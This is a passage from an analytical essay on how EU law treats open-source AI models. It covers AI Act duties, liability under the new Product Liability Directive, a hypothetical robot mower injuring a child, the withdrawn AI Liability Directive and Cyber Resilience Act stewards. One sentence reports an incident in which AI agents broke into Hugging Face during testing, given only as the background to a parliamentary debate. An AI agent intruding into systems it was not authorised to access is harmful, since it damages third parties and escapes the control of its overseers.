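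Schnurr also considers information from suppliers vital for providers of high-risk systems. But he warns that suppliers who find the duties uncertain or excessive may stop offering their work for high-risk uses, including medical ones where AI could do a lot of good. The warning is plausible for volunteers, who gain nothing when a stranger sells a product that uses their work. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and others, although he alone is responsible for its views.

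The company can instead choose a better-documented model or train its own. Open weights also let it test the model more thoroughly than a closed service would. These options protect applicants only if the company gives up a model it cannot document, which may be the cheapest available.

Better documentation would reduce the problem without a duty to cooperate. *Compliance Cards* (2024) proposes standard, machine-readable records for datasets, models and finished projects. The people who know each part best would fill in its record in advance, and an algorithm would combine the records to predict whether the whole project complies with the Act. The student could then answer the company's questions once, when she publishes. She would have to do this voluntarily, because the law does not require it.

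### Companies may call restricted models open

Lighter duties give companies a reason to call a model open even when they restrict what people can do with it. A firm might publish the weights but forbid commercial use, and still be known as an open-source developer.

The Act's definition should exclude that firm. Under Recital 102, people must be free to use, change and redistribute the work, though the licence may require them to credit the provider and keep comparable terms. But Interoperable Europe, an EU site on public-sector software, notes that Article 25(4) uses the term "free and open-source licence" without further explanation. A company will usually be the first to judge whether its own licence qualifies, and a regulator may look at it only later.

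Training data are a bigger gap, because a provider can keep them private and still qualify for the exemption in Article 53(2). It must publish a summary of the content, but it need not keep the fuller documentation of training and testing that regulators could otherwise request. The exemption does not require a searchable dataset like the one the Lensa reporter relied on. Lawmakers could close much of the gap by giving the lighter duties only to developers who publish their data or describe them in detail. Medical records and copyrighted books are hard to share lawfully, but developers who use them could still explain where the data came from and how they selected them.

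## Product liability: who pays when open-source AI causes harm

The AI Act does not provide compensation for injuries, but a person hurt by an AI product can seek it under national laws based on the EU's 1985 product liability directive. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is about to replace that directive and covers products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December. The 1985 rules still apply to products supplied earlier.

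The new directive largely follows McKinley's rule on open-source components. A company that builds a free component into its product is liable for defects in that component, and the component's author is not liable if they did not supply it commercially.

### GitHub's position on liability

McKinley's *Fortune* article was about compliance, so her connection to this law is through GitHub's general position that the companies that build products should be responsible. In its 2022 paper on the AI Act, GitHub cited the Commission's draft of the directive, which exempted open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and asked for "similar clarity" in the AI Act. To support its claim that platforms like itself are not distributors, GitHub also cited a recital in the draft that treated source code as "pure information". That autumn, Cihon wrote that he did not find the draft's definition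 of commercial supply "overly concerning", though he invited others to disagree.

GitHub was more critical of the same phrase, "commercial activity", in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices. In *Making the Cyber Resilience Act work for open source software developers* (2023), GitHub called the phrase's scope unclear and proposed "paid or monetised product" instead. It wanted technical support, consulting and sponsorship to fall outside the law, and gave the example of NLnet Labs, a non-profit that writes open-source software and sells support for it. GitHub may have been more critical because the security draft listed paid support as a sign of commercial activity, while the liability draft mentioned only charging a price and using personal data.

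### What the directive covers

Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 directive. Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and the provider of an AI system is its manufacturer. Information is not a product, however, and Recital 13 classes "the mere source code of software" as information.

A trained model doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its weights are a file of numbers, which looks like information, but they determine what the program does when it runs. The directive does not mention weights, but a court could treat them as software or as a "component", a term that includes intangible items built into a product.

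Individuals, but not companies, can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool has no claim under this directive. GitHub probably has little exposure as the seller of Copilot, because bad code mostly causes financial loss to businesses.

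Article 2(2) excludes open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially. Under Recital 14, contributing to such software does not count as supplying it on the market, and neither does uploading it to an open repository, unless the uploader is acting commercially. Non-profits are usually outside the directive too. The draft recital that GitHub quoted in 2022 did not include these reassurances. Under Recital 15, when a commercial product contains a free component, the product's manufacturer is liable instead of the component's author.

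National rules on negligence still apply to the author despite this exclusion. It is unclear which models qualify. Recital 14 describes software whose source code is open and whose licence lets anyone use, change and share it. A licence that forbids some uses seems to fail that test, but the directive gives no guidance on a model whose weights are public and whose training code and data are secret.

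An "as is" licence does not protect a commercial publisher from an injured person's claim. Under Article 15, no contract term can limit or exclude liability to that person, even if they accepted the licence.

### A robot mower injures a child

Suppose a company downloads a free vision model, builds it into a robot mower and sells the mower in Germany in 2027. The model is supposed to recognise people and animals so that the mower stops for them. Its training images included very few small children lying on the ground, and the mower runs over a four-year-old's foot.

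The family can sue the mower company no matter who made the model. Liability is strict, so they do not have to show that the company was careless. A warning in the manual is unlikely to help the company avoid liability, because a warning does not make an unsafe product safe, and manufacturers have to allow for children's foreseeable behavior.

Several rules make the family's case easier to prove. Once they present a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't. The court must also presume a defect if the mower didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the injury. They don't have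 to explain how the model works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The last rule especially helps the child when the model came from a stranger, because the mower company may have no training records to disclose. The directive leaves it to national law whether a court can demand them from someone who is not a party to the case.

Whether anybody else has to pay depends on who published the model.

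If the developer is **a hobbyist** who trained the model in her spare time and earns nothing from it, the directive does not apply to her, and the mower company pays all the compensation. The family could try suing her for negligence under German law, but she had never heard of the mower.

**A company that sells support** might give the model away and charge for help installing it. Recital 14 does not mention support, so the company could argue that it sells a service and supplies the model for free. The family could answer that the free model attracts paying customers, and that Article 4(7) covers free supply "in the course of a commercial activity". A court might also draw on the AI Act's recitals, which count paid support as commercial, though they explain a different law. The family's argument would be stronger if the mower company had bought a support contract.

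**A large firm that promotes its cloud service** releases the model free in the hope that developers will rent its computers to run it. This is probably commercial, because under Recital 26 free supply can have "an economic or business character", as when a company gives products away in a sponsoring campaign. GitHub's proposed wording for the Cyber Resilience Act would probably have covered this firm too, since it applied to a maker that offers a software platform to monetise other services. The firm might argue that it published the model as research and that the mower company never used its cloud.

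If the publisher did act commercially and the model was defective, the family can claim the full amount from either company. Whichever one pays can then seek a share from the other under national law. A small software company can protect itself by having the mower company agree beforehand not to seek a share from it. Nobody yet knows whether the standard disclaimer in an open-source licence counts as such an agreement.

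The publisher would also have defences. It is not liable if the fault lay in the mower's design, for example because the company mounted the camera too high to see a child on the ground. If the company retrained the model, the publisher may be able to show that the defect probably arose afterwards. If the publisher first supplied the model in 2025, the 1985 rules may govern its liability even though the mower is new, and the old dispute about software would return.

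In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects the practical effects of the German law to become clear only with the first judgments. Courts will likely have to clarify the commercial activity test more than most other parts of the directive.

### Countries that miss the deadline

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm survey published less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had published drafts. The remaining twelve had not, and five of those had made no known progress.

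Germany has since adopted its law, which keeps the exemption for non-commercial open source. The Bundestag voted on 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. Austria is likely to be late. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, an article on his personal website, Januschewsky (2026) found no government bill before the Austrian parliament on 4 December.

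The delay matters to injured people because a directive alone does not create duties between private parties. If the same mower hurt a child in a country that had not yet passed a new law, the family would have to rely on the old one. Courts must interpret that old law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

The national laws should be similar, since states may not offer more or less protection than the directive except where it says so. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but states may exclude this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do so. The defence could be important for AI, because developers may not know how to find a fault before it causes harm.

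### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people with fault-based claims. A claimant may be able to prove that a company was careless but not that its carelessness caused the AI to produce a harmful result. The directive would have allowed courts to presume that causal link in such cases.

GitHub had argued that general-purpose models should be kept out of the AI Act because the proposal was "adequate to address needs" for them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. By then the AI Act had its own duties for general-purpose models, so they were still regulated, but the withdrawal removed a protection that GitHub had relied on in arguing for lighter rules.

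Part of the pressure on companies to choose well-documented models survives, because the new Product Liability Directive has similar presumptions for people who suffer injury. Other claims now depend mainly on national law, without the common presumption:

- claims that a deployer was careless, such as the patient's claim against the hospital in the triage example
- claims by businesses, and claims for purely financial loss
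- negligence claims against the author of a non-commercial model

The rejected job applicant may still have rights under equality or data protection law, but she too has lost the help the proposal offered in proving fault-based claims.

The European Parliament debated the gap on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full set of rules. But that Act does little for an injured person, since its fines go to the state.

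The demand to cover testing followed an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Product liability suits such a case badly, because it protects people rather than companies and generally starts when a product is put on the market or into use. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, named Axel Voss among the members of parliament who had spoken about gaps in the law. GitHub had backed Voss's wording on open source in 2022. If lawmakers extend liability to development, they will have to decide again how to treat volunteers.

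### Developers may not know whether they are commercial

Many open-source projects take donations, employ a few people or sell some support, and their developers cannot be sure whether the exemption covers them. Januschewsky, who was about to test his own app with outside users, thought that a free tool on a company's website would not be exempt, but was not sure. Someone in his position has to decide whether to publish before any court has explained what qualifies.

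A narrower test would also have drawbacks. If the directive covered only software that people pay for, the cloud firm in the mower example could escape liability by giving its model away, even though it expects to profit. The wide wording stops companies from avoiding liability in this way.

Lawmakers could still make the test clearer without narrowing it that far. In the Cyber Resilience Act, they kept the term "commercial activity" but added explanations, which GitHub welcomed in *What the EU's new software legislation means for developers*. Under that act, accepting donations without intending to make a profit does not make a project commercial, and neither does funding from manufacturers alone. The Product Liability Directive has no similar passage on donations or sponsorship. Courts could reasonably interpret the directive in line with the act, but developers cannot be sure they will.

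### The company that should pay may be insolvent

Rules that put liability on the integrator compensate victims only if the integrator can pay. If the mower company is a start-up that goes bankrupt after a series of accidents, and the model's author was a hobbyist, the family has no other manufacturer to sue. The shop that sold the mower becomes liable only when nobody in the EU further up the chain can be identified, so the company's bankruptcy does not make the shop liable. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such victims, but does not require them to.

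Making the hobbyist liable would rarely help the family, because she could not pay for a child's lifelong care either. The objection is stronger when the model comes from a non-profit with rich donors, which might remain exempt while the family gets nothing from a bankrupt start-up.

Compulsory insurance for makers of dangerous machines would be a better remedy than suing volunteers, since it would pay out no matter which component failed. The directive does not require it, but the Commission must look at the availability of product liability insurance when it reviews the directive by December 2030.

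### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Another objection is that exempting a model's author from liability removes one reason for her to prevent accidents. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. In the mower example, that could be the model's author. If she added pictures of small children to the training data, she would improve every product that uses her model, and manufacturers would not each have to discover the weakness separately.

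But the mower company can take precautions that she cannot, because it knows that the model will control a blade and she may never have heard of that use. It can test the mower with child-sized dummies and fit a bumper that stops the motor on contact, which would protect children from faults in any model.

Security flaws in ordinary software give GitHub's position some support. GitHub argued that open-source developers often fix flaws promptly but companies are slow to install the fixes. In 2017, for example, the credit agency Equifax failed to install a fix that volunteers had already released, and exposed the data of nearly 150 million people. The comparison is weaker for a trained model, because there may be no fix to install until somebody collects new data.

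So the cheapest way to prevent harm depends on the fault. The directive reflects this for commercial publishers, who share liability when their component is defective. It exempts non-commercial authors even when they could easily have fixed the problem. The exemption is defensible for hobbyists, who could pay little in damages, but less so for large organisations that give their models away.

### Light duties for stewards

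The Cyber Resilience Act has an intermediate category, the "steward", for some of these organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use by others, such as a foundation that maintains a widely used library. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, tell the authorities about flaws in its projects that it knows attackers are exploiting, and encourage developers to share information about flaws. Individuals who contribute code to somebody else's project have no duties under the Act.

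GitHub accepted this compromise. Felix Reda, its director of developer policy, wrote in GitHub's account of the law that the result places responsibility more clearly on "those entities that have the resources to act". The reporting duties began in September 2026, and the rest of the Act applies from December 2027.

A similar duty for AI models might require a foundation to publish a warning when it learns that its vision model fails to detect small children. The mower company could then change its product before an accident. The duty would burden the foundation much less than strict liability, and would cover upstream developers whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. But it would not compensate a child already hurt, and a foundation that never tested its model might have nothing to report.

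The Cyber Resilience Act also makes downstream companies contribute to the software they use. A manufacturer that fixes a security flaw in an open-source component must offer the fix to the project, and it can pay for a voluntary check of the component's security. The work falls to the company with the money, and the component's other users benefit. Offering a fix for an AI model would be harder, because the mower company might have to share the pictures of children it used to retrain the model.
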